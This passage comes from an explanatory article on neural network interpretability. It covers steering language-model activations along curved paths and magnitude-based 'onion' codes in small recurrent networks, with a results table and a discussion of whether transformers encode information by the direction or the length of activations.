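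The jumps also suggest that the weekdays are not on a flat circle at this layer. For the flat circle above, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), a short vector that still points between Tuesday and Wednesday, so a model that used only the angle would pass through both days. Layer 28 is close to the output of a 32-layer model, and each answer may already have its own direction there. A mixture of Monday and Thursday would then favour those two days and skip the ones between.

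The same approach also worked on a surface. When the prompt was a random walk between words arranged on a hidden 5 × 5 grid, Llama's activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one axis of the sheet changed the row and mostly kept the column the same, while moving in a straight line again produced jumps.

Other experiments in 2026 also found some advantages to steering along curves. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a whole probability distribution over numbers. Straight-line steering pushed the predictions far from any distribution with the intended spread, while steering along a fitted curve kept them much closer. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) learned the paths without labelled averages. Its method reached the target answer on all four arithmetic tasks, but its intermediate outputs were more natural than the baselines' only when there were few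 possible answers. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that curved paths helped most where the activations were strongly curved, in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. A straight vector may therefore be good enough for many behaviours.

### Codes that use size instead of direction

Olah's definition excludes some codes, including one reported in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024). They trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that compresses all its input so far into one vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest networks represented a token's position in the sequence by the size of its vector.

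Suppose token A has the vector (1, 0), and the network multiplies the first token's vector by 1 and the second's by 0.1. The reading along A is then 1 if only the first token is A, 0.1 if only the second is, 1.1 if both are, and 0 if neither is. The second token is A when the reading is 0.1 or 1.1 but not when it is 0 or 1, so no threshold on this reading can detect whether the second token is A. The network has to output the token with the largest magnitude, subtract it, and then read the next. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. The contributions still add, but scaling a vector changes what it represents, because shrinking "A in first place" turns it into "A in second place".

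To test the idea, they tried three ways of changing one token in the stored sequence. The first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, the second looked for one for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and the third added a token difference scaled by an amount learned for each position.

| Size of the network's vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
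| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion method also works on large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The case for small networks also depends on the failure of the linear methods. Linear and MLP probes that read the whole sequence at once also failed on the 64-dimensional networks, while a probe that removed one token at a time was 98% accurate. The onion method learned a separate scale for each coordinate, so a token's direction may shift somewhat between positions, unlike in the simple example.

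Limited space probably explains the difference. With 30 possible tokens and nine positions, a linear code must distinguish 270 combinations, while an onion code needs only 30 directions. Csordás and colleagues didn't test any transformers, but suspect that they could use similar codes because they have far more features than dimensions. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists the onion code only for the recurrent networks.

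Most of the available evidence suggests that transformers encode information in the direction of activations more than in their length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained probes on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Rescaling every activation to the same length hardly affected the probes' accuracy, and probes that saw only the length did little better than chance. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined heads that could have encoded a token's position in the length of their outputs, and found that the outputs moved along a smooth two-dimensional curve instead. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) gives normalization as one reason to expect this, since it limits how much the residual stream's length can vary. The main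 exception is *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), which links length to a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. It presents this link as a working hypothesis for models with LayerNorm that may not hold for models with RMSNorm.

These tests don't rule out an onion code. In the example, if B is (0, 1), the sequence AB gives (1, 0.1) and BA gives (0.1, 1). Both vectors have the same length, so a probe given only the length couldn't distinguish them. Normalization would preserve the difference, because it keeps the ratio between coordinates. A direct test would have to check whether one direction carries different information at different scales.
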